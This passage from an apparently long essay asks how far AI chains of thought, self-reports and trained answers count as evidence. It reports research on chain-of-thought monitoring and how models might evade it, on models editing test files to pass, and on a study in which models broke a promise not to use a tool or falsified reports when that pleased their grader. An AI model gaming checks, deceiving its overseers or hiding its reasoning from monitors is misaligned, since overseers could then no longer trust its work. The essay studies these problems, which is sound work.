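This means that more answers could have come from unwritten computation, so a plausible chain of reasoning is weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer than it would be if the model could not have answered without writing one. It doesn't show that the chains models write have become false.

### What an unfaithful chain can still reveal

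A chain of thought may omit causes and still be very informative. Suppose a programming agent writes that it will edit a failing test to make it pass. A supervisor who reads this can stop the edit, even if the chain doesn't mention what led the agent to the plan. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that monitoring the chain for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

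A chain of thought can predict a model's answer without causing it, if the same internal computation produces both. Editing the chain would then leave the answer unchanged. A chain that fails the deletion tests may therefore carry plenty of information about what the model will do and still be a bad explanation of why. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that encourages the chain to retain as much information as possible about the output. If the method works, it would make chains better predictors of the output, but it would not by itself make the written steps causes of that output.

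There is also reason to expect that some chains of thought cause the answers that follow them. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that a network can do only a limited amount of sequential computation before it produces the next token, so when the reasoning is long enough it has to write down intermediate results, as a person does in long division. If they are right, the chains for the hardest tasks, which matter most, should also be the most informative.

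*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tests the argument on four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families, and finds that monitoring can fail even when the model needs the chain to reach its answer. For instance, a model might need written arithmetic to work out a price, but never mention that a planted remark determined which discount it applied. The chain would then include one real cause of the answer and omit another.

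The value of a chain of thought as evidence also depends on how well the model can control what it shows. In March 2026, OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at this, and got worse with more post-training and longer reasoning. By November, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had reported that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can increase control. They describe both this control and the ability to reason without writing as imperfect indicators, but expect the two together to make more capable models harder to monitor.

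### Where a model's statements about consciousness come from

A model may also make statements about itself that aren't about a particular answer, such as "I don't have feelings". Anthropic, among others, already collects these statements. It interviews each model it retires and records the preferences the model expresses. Researchers can't plant or delete a feeling the way they can a hint, so Šekrst began by tracing where such statements come from.

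The study used models whose developers had published saved copies, called checkpoints, from different points in training. It covered 66 pretraining checkpoints of two small models, Pythia and OLMo 2, and three stages of OLMo 2's post-training. Šekrst gave them 40 fixed test items, collected about 90,000 continuations, and counted phrases in the training data. These are the counts per billion tokens for three of the phrases:

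| Phrase | Pythia's pretraining text | Approximation of OLMo 2's pretraining text | Example dialogues | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 | 203 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

The first row compares how often the phrase occurs relative to the amount of text. It occurs roughly 1,700 times in the example dialogues and about 730 times in the pretraining text used for comparison, which is about 4,000 times as long as the dialogues.

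OLMo 2 did not pick up the standard denial during pretraining, although Šekrst had expected it to because the text included chatbot transcripts. At the end of pretraining, the model assigned "feelings" a 0.1% probability of following the words "As an AI language model, I don't have", and "access" 96%. After fine-tuning on the example dialogues, the probabilities were 25% for "feelings" and 24% for "access". The base model could write a story in which a chatbot denied being conscious, but it regularly wrote as the chatbot only after fine-tuning.

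The finished model's answers changed with the wording of the prompt. It denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers to "Are you conscious?", but said it was conscious in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly. When asked for a single word with no hedging, it said no 15 times and yes 9 times, although this instruction favours neither answer. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 attempts, with riverside walks and birdsong.

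Chat software adds markers, which users never see, to show whose turn it is to speak. Removing these markers also raised how often the finished model said it had an inner life, from 8% to 32% on a set of ten questions about the subject.

The model may have been following a genre when it wrote the diary, since most diaries in the training text describe human lives. Šekrst accepts this explanation but applies it to the denial as well, because chatbot transcripts are also a genre, and in the example dialogues the chatbot says it has no feelings.

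### Three conditions for a self-report

Šekrst proposes three conditions that a system's report must meet to be admissible as evidence about its inner states:

- Frame invariance: the content of the report stays the same when someone rewords the question, even if the new wording presupposes the opposite answer.
- Self-specificity: the word "I" refers to the system that produces the report, under all those wordings.
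- Provenance: either no stage of training selected texts so as to make this form of words the system's default, or experiments show that the report depends on an internal state. In the second case, researchers must be able to identify the state by something other than its tendency to produce such reports, and changing it while keeping the prompt fixed must change the report.

The last condition, provenance, develops the causal requirement that Šekrst places on all testimonial evidence. Base models meet the first form of this condition because nobody trained them to talk about themselves in a set way, but they fail the other two conditions. The finished model fails frame invariance and provenance, and Šekrst leaves open whether its "I" refers to the deployed system.

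These failures affect denials as well as affirmations. The people who compare answers in post-training see only text and can't check whether the model has the state in question. If it did have feelings, they would reward the same denials. As far as this training goes, a denial is equally probable whether or not the model has feelings, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Šekrst concedes that this doesn't weaken other grounds for thinking consciousness in current models very unlikely. But a person who holds that view can't cite the model's denial as confirmation.

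Frame invariance may be too strict as a necessary condition. A witness might change her story under threat, but her account without threats may still depend on what she saw. Similarly, an instruction to ignore guidelines could override a report that normally depends on some state. The one-word result is harder to explain this way, since it came from a request about length.

People meet the provenance condition in its second form. They learn from others as children how to talk about feelings, but their reports of a sensation vary with the strength of the stimulus, and brain damage can separate the report from the state. Human reports can also fail. Šekrst cites a 1977 paper in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found that people confidently gave causes for their own behaviour that they could not have been tracking, much as a model's chain of thought may give reasons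 that did not produce its answer.

The models in Šekrst's experiments have between 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than current chatbots. Nobody outside the large companies can trace those chatbots' training data in the same way. A larger model with more post-training might give the same answer under every wording, but that alone would not make its answer admissible, because developers could have trained the consistency too. Šekrst concludes that nobody has shown these reports to depend on the states they describe, which is a weaker claim than saying they don't.

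### Changing a state and checking the report

To test that dependence, researchers have to alter something inside the model and see whether the report changes accordingly. How they choose what to alter matters. Kim and colleagues (2026) took the difference between a model's internal values when it affirmed consciousness and when it denied it, and adding this difference during new conversations changed the model's statements about itself. Šekrst objects that they had simply added a tendency to make such statements. Pushing a barometer's needle by hand also changes the reading, but doesn't show that the barometer responds to air pressure.

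Jack Lindsey's 2025 work at Anthropic avoids this problem. Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into a model and checked whether the model's report about itself matched. The experimenter knows which concept is present without asking the model. According to Šekrst, models of Anthropic's Opus class succeeded about 20% of the time under favourable conditions, with almost no false positives, and Lindsey describes the ability as unreliable and dependent on context. Šekrst cites Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who swapped one concept for another, as another example of choosing the state independently of the report.

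Even if a model detects only 20% of inserted concepts, its report of one is strong evidence when false alarms are rare. Suppose it reports a concept in 1% of the cases where none was inserted. A positive report then has a likelihood ratio of 0.20 divided by 0.01, or 20, about the same as the bridge inspector's. A report of nothing unusual has a ratio of 0.80 divided by 0.99, or about 0.8, so it is very weak evidence. Someone who gave a 50% chance that a concept was present would lower this only to about 45%.

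An inserted concept can also affect a report without the model detecting anything. Inserting a pattern for "bread" might make the word more likely in any sentence, including one about the model's own thoughts. The low rate of false positives doesn't exclude this, since it covers only cases where no concept was inserted. A useful control would be to ask the model about something else and check whether "bread" appears there too.

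It is also unclear how far success in these experiments extends to other reports. Šekrst requires the faculty behind a report to be sensitive to the system's states, but doesn't require every report to vary with them. One could therefore argue that a model's ability to detect inserted concepts gives its statements about feelings some credibility, but this argument needs evidence that the same process produces both kinds of statement. A model could detect an inserted concept while its statements about feelings followed the example dialogues.

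With people, other evidence helps fill this gap. Khadangi (2026), in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, points out that researchers interpret human reports of experience against a background of behavioural, neural, developmental and physiological evidence. A reader who finds a model's description of unease convincing may be supplying that background from their own experience. The model was trained on people's descriptions of their own unease, so its description could be accurate about those people and carry no information about the model.

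## Rewarding the steps or the answer

Developers can reward a model for writing good steps, whether or not those steps produced its answer. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a person or program scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score depends only on the final answer in outcome supervision, and on the individual steps in process supervision.

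### Two errors that cancel

A simple outcome reward is:

R = 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer, and 0 otherwise

For process supervision, *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) uses a judge model that estimates the probability that each step contains no error. That probability is the step's reward, r, and the reward for a solution with n steps is the product:

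R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Suppose a toll bridge charges £4 for a car and £9 for a lorry, and a problem asks how much it collects from 12 cars and 7 lorries. The correct working is 48 + 63 = 111. A model writes:

1. 4 × 12 = 46
2. 9 × 7 = 65
3. 46 + 65 = 111

The first product is £2 too low and the second is £2 too high, so the total is right. The outcome reward is 1, the same as for a flawless solution. A good judge might give the steps 0.05, 0.05 and 0.95, which multiply to a process reward of about 0.002. If the judge gave every step of a flawless solution 0.95, the process reward would be about 0.86.

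Outcome supervision makes the faulty multiplications slightly more likely on this problem. Over thousands of problems, it will usually discourage them, because 4 × 12 = 46 rarely leads to the right answer. The product formula also has a weakness, since a flawless 20-step solution whose steps each score 0.95 would score only 0.36 overall.

### Uesato and Lightman

Real models also reach right answers through wrong steps. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, describe a problem in which a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. A model correctly answered that he uses 12 masks in two days, but its working included the claim that "there are 2 days in a day".

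The researchers trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on primary-school problems. One version imitated worked solutions that people had written, which counts as process supervision because it supplies every step. Another went through several rounds of writing 96 attempts at each problem and training on those that reached the right number. The only human-written steps it had were in five worked examples in its prompt.

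The two versions gave wrong final answers about equally often, 22.3% of the time for the first and 23.5% for the second, which was trained on answers. But among solutions with the right answer, people found a wrong step in 11.4% of the first version's and 19.8% of the second's. The raters often disagreed, so the size of this difference is uncertain, but the second version did worse whichever way the errors were counted. The rates were 4.8% and 7.9% for errors that both raters saw, and 18.0% and 31.7% for errors that either saw.

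Uesato and colleagues also trained two judge models, one on people's marks for individual steps and the other only to predict, after each step, whether the solution would end with the right number. Surprisingly, the second judge's predictions matched people's marks on the steps 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on just 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the final answer.

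This made the outcome-trained judge a useful substitute for human markers. When the researchers trained a model against the judge's scores instead of directly against the final answers, the share of right answers with a wrong step fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps usually lead to bad answers. A chatbot rewarded for users' reported satisfaction might earn more reward by manipulating them.

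In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used harder, competition-style problems and collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps. They used the labels to train a judge that picked the best of many solutions, not the model that wrote the solutions. The judge's choices were right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a judge trained on outcomes and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. Uesato and colleagues had found almost no difference in final answers between their two judges. Lightman's team may have found a difference because they used harder problems or many more labels.

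### Step-level rewards since 2025

*MM-PRM* (2025) describes labels from human experts as high-quality but slow and expensive to collect. A common substitute is to have a model finish the solution many times from a given step and score the step by the fraction of attempts that reach the right answer. If 45 of 50 attempts do, the step scores 0.9.

These scores rate each step by the outcomes that follow it. If a model usually corrects the mistake after writing 4 × 12 = 46, the faulty step will get a high score. A sound step at the start of a difficult method may get a low score.

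Researchers have also applied step judges outside mathematics. *BioPRM* (2026) checks the steps of biological protocols. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a judge for retrieval-augmented generation. This judge has to check both the logic of a step and its support in the retrieved passages, because a step can be logical but unsupported.

Learned judges have weaknesses. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding that existing step judges usually fail to generalise to problems harder than those in two standard collections, and that they did worse than language models simply prompted to criticise each step. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained on a judge's scores may exploit systematic flaws in the judge without reasoning any better.

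### Judgements and checks

Training on rewards can link a model's answers only to things that affect the rewards. When a person gives the reward, a fact can affect it only through that person's beliefs.

Suppose engineers believe that a new type of cable can carry 50 tonnes, but it can carry only 42. A judge who shares their belief will reward a model for answering 50 and penalise it for answering 42. If the reward instead depended on a machine that pulls a sample of the cable until it snaps, the model would be rewarded for answering 42, whatever the engineers believed. Such a test can reveal an error that everyone involved shares, as Stanford's photographs could have.

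Both judgements and checks can apply to either final answers or steps:

| | A judgement | A check |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | A user rates a reply | A test suite runs a finished program |
| Each step | An expert marks each line of a solution | A proof checker tests each line of a proof |

Process supervision and outcome supervision can therefore each involve judgement or checking. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a learned step judge as open to gaming and hard to inspect, and proposes replacing its predictions with programmed checks. Even comparing numbers with an answer key depends partly on the beliefs of whoever wrote the key. If the toll problem's author had miscalculated the total as £113, the program would reward that answer.

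A judge may also pass on more than its opinions on the subject. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that scores can transmit hidden traits from the judge to the model it trains.

The comparison with painting is least worrying when the judges are experts. Someone who reworks 4 × 12 will believe it is 48 because it is 48, so that belief is an excellent link to the fact. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) uses medical expertise to build a judge that gives low scores to invented treatments and to omissions, such as a missing MRI scan. But the paper aims to pick notes that are both accurate and preferred by doctors, and a doctor might prefer a tidy note to an accurate one.

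Experts are less help when a claim is hard to check. The labelling rules in *VersaPRM* (2025) mark a step as bad if verifying it would take extensive effort, even if the step is correct. This is a sensible way to keep labels reliable, but it means the reward favours true claims that a judge can easily confirm over other true claims.

Checks have gaps too. A program that handles dates might pass every test and still fail on 29 February because nobody thought to test that date. A model may also find a way to pass without doing the task. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models by rewarding code that passed its tests. Both learned to edit the test files, so passing no longer depended on whether the code worked.

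Uesato and colleagues recommend rewarding outcomes where a reliable and complete measure exists, and steps otherwise. They also give a reason, unrelated to accuracy, to prefer having people judge the steps. If people score each action when it happens, a model gains no reward for that action by influencing their later opinions. If the reward is the user's satisfaction at the end of a long conversation, the model may gain reward by changing what the user wants.

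### When behaviour follows the grader

Even if the process that scores a model's attempts (the grader) is perfect, we may not know what the model has learned from it. If the grader rewards exactly what users want, a model that has learned to do what users want will behave just like one that has learned to do whatever the grader rewards. Either would be enough to explain the good behaviour, so more testing of the same sort can't show which the model has learned.

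Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model had learned about its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points in a single reinforcement-learning run without safety training, made pairs of copies of each, and trained the copies further on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred single quotation marks in code and users who preferred double. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

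The documents had to set the two against each other. In early trials that described the preference of only one party, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing. With opposed preferences, the researchers could measure which one the code followed:

gap = logit(rate of single quotes if the grader prefers them) − logit(rate if the users prefer them)

For example, rates of 80% and 30% would give a gap of about 2.2. A positive gap means the model's style followed the grader. The researchers used three features of coding style and also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law.

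Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's lead over every other party grew from the early versions to the late ones. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so it is less likely that the later versions had just learned the documents better.

Another experiment set honesty against finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could then complete its work only by breaking the promise. These are the rates at which it did so:

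| | Documents: grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Documents: grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

A test in which models could falsify regulatory reports showed the same pattern, with a small difference for the early version and a large one for the late version. This result bears most directly on testimony because both copies had to report the same facts, but how often each falsified them depended on what it had learned about its grader.

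The evidence comes from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks, and on two of the four main coding tests the increase was smaller and less certain. In December 2026, vigji reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that the effect did not replicate in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. That was one person's course project, and Højmark and colleagues had cautioned that their method took a lot of adjustment, so finding no effect in a new model might only mean that the documents hadn't worked. For now, their result justifies testing other models but is a weak basis for predicting how any particular chatbot behaves.

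### Which habits training spreads

Teun van der Weij and colleagues offer a more general account in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. They aim to give researchers quantities to compare and test in place of qualitative arguments about why misaligned traits spread.

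A trait can spread without causing reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits change in a population. In a simple simulation, reward depended on the quality of an action, and some traits were merely correlated with quality. Traits became more common if they were correlated with high reward and rarer if they were correlated with low reward.

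Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a problem. Five use confident wording, and four of those are right. Five use cautious wording, and two of those are right. The average reward is 0.6, but the confident attempts average 0.8, so training makes confident wording more common although nobody rewarded it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how much weight a behaviour gains from one batch of attempts:

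gain = k × (share of attempts with the behaviour) × (their average advantage)

Here k is a constant that depends on the training method, and the advantage is how far the reward exceeds the average, in suitable units. Using the raw difference of 0.2, confident wording gains 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1k. A behaviour with the same advantage that appeared in only 1% of attempts would gain 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002k. So what a model does before this training strongly affects which habits grow.

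The example also shows how training can destroy evidence. At first, the model sounds confident in four of its six right attempts and one of its four wrong ones, so confident wording has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 in favour of a right answer. If training makes the model sound confident every time, the ratio falls to 1. The model may be more accurate, but its tone no longer helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones.

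Van der Weij and colleagues predict that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, including reward-seeking. This could happen even if variety discourages narrow tricks, such as editing one particular test file, that are useless elsewhere. *Physics of RL* reached the same hypothesis from a toy mathematical model, in which enough variety let reward-seeking prevail even when it was very rare at the start.

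Broad training can spread good habits too. OpenAI reports that rewarding beneficial traits, such as truthfulness, in realistic conversations improved behaviour well beyond the training examples, and that the improvement persisted under adversarial pressure. This is encouraging, but a model that is good at working out what graders want could also do well on many such tests.

### Links that last after training

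A model can keep the habits its training rewarded, but a reward given last year could not have depended on a bridge closure that happened this morning.

Rewarding a model's steps can still make it better at passing on information in its input. When the model restating the road authority's notice answered "closed" from memory 8% of the time, its answer "closed" had a likelihood ratio of about 7.6. If step-level rewards for using retrieved passages cut that 8% to 2%, the ratio would rise to about 14. With no notice in its input, the model answers "closed" from memory every time, so the ratio is 1 both before and after the training.

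Developers who want search agents to cite sources faithfully have to reward faithful citation itself. Khan and Bhuyan tested agents that had been rewarded in training only for correct final answers, and found that they cited no more faithfully than the model they were trained from.

A judge used in training can also be used in the finished system. Uesato and colleagues had their step judge choose among 96 solutions to each new problem, and the chosen answers were wrong 14.1% of the time. When the system declined to answer the 30% of problems on which the judge's scores were lowest, the error rate on the rest fell to 2.7%. Used this way, the judge affects which answer the reader sees as well as the model's general behaviour. But it still assesses only the written working, so it could catch a bad inference from the notice but not an out-of-date notice.

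### Knowing how a model was trained

Cohen and Meskin argue that people accept photographs as evidence partly because they recognise the type and believe that pictures of that type carry information. The description "this model was trained against test suites and proof checkers" may seem to identify a type of source in the same way.

The label "photograph" describes how someone made a particular picture, whereas a training history describes how someone made a model that then writes many kinds of answer. Test suites may have shaped much of its Python code, old books its account of a medieval king, and raters' preferences its advice about a noisy neighbour. A reader can usually tell a photograph from a painting at a glance, but the model writes all these answers in the same fluent style.

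A reader who learns that a developer ran tests on millions of programs during training still has some reason to trust the model's code more than its legal advice. But the model's record on similar questions would be better evidence, because it also reflects whether the training worked. Højmark and colleagues' experiments are a reason not to rely on training history alone, since the same rewards can fit both a model that follows its users and one that follows its grader.

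For an AI's answer, the closest equivalent of "this is a photograph" is a fact about that particular answer, such as "this program passed these tests" or "a checker accepted this proof." A reader who knows such a fact doesn't need to know how the developer trained the model, but does need to know that the model couldn't edit the tests.
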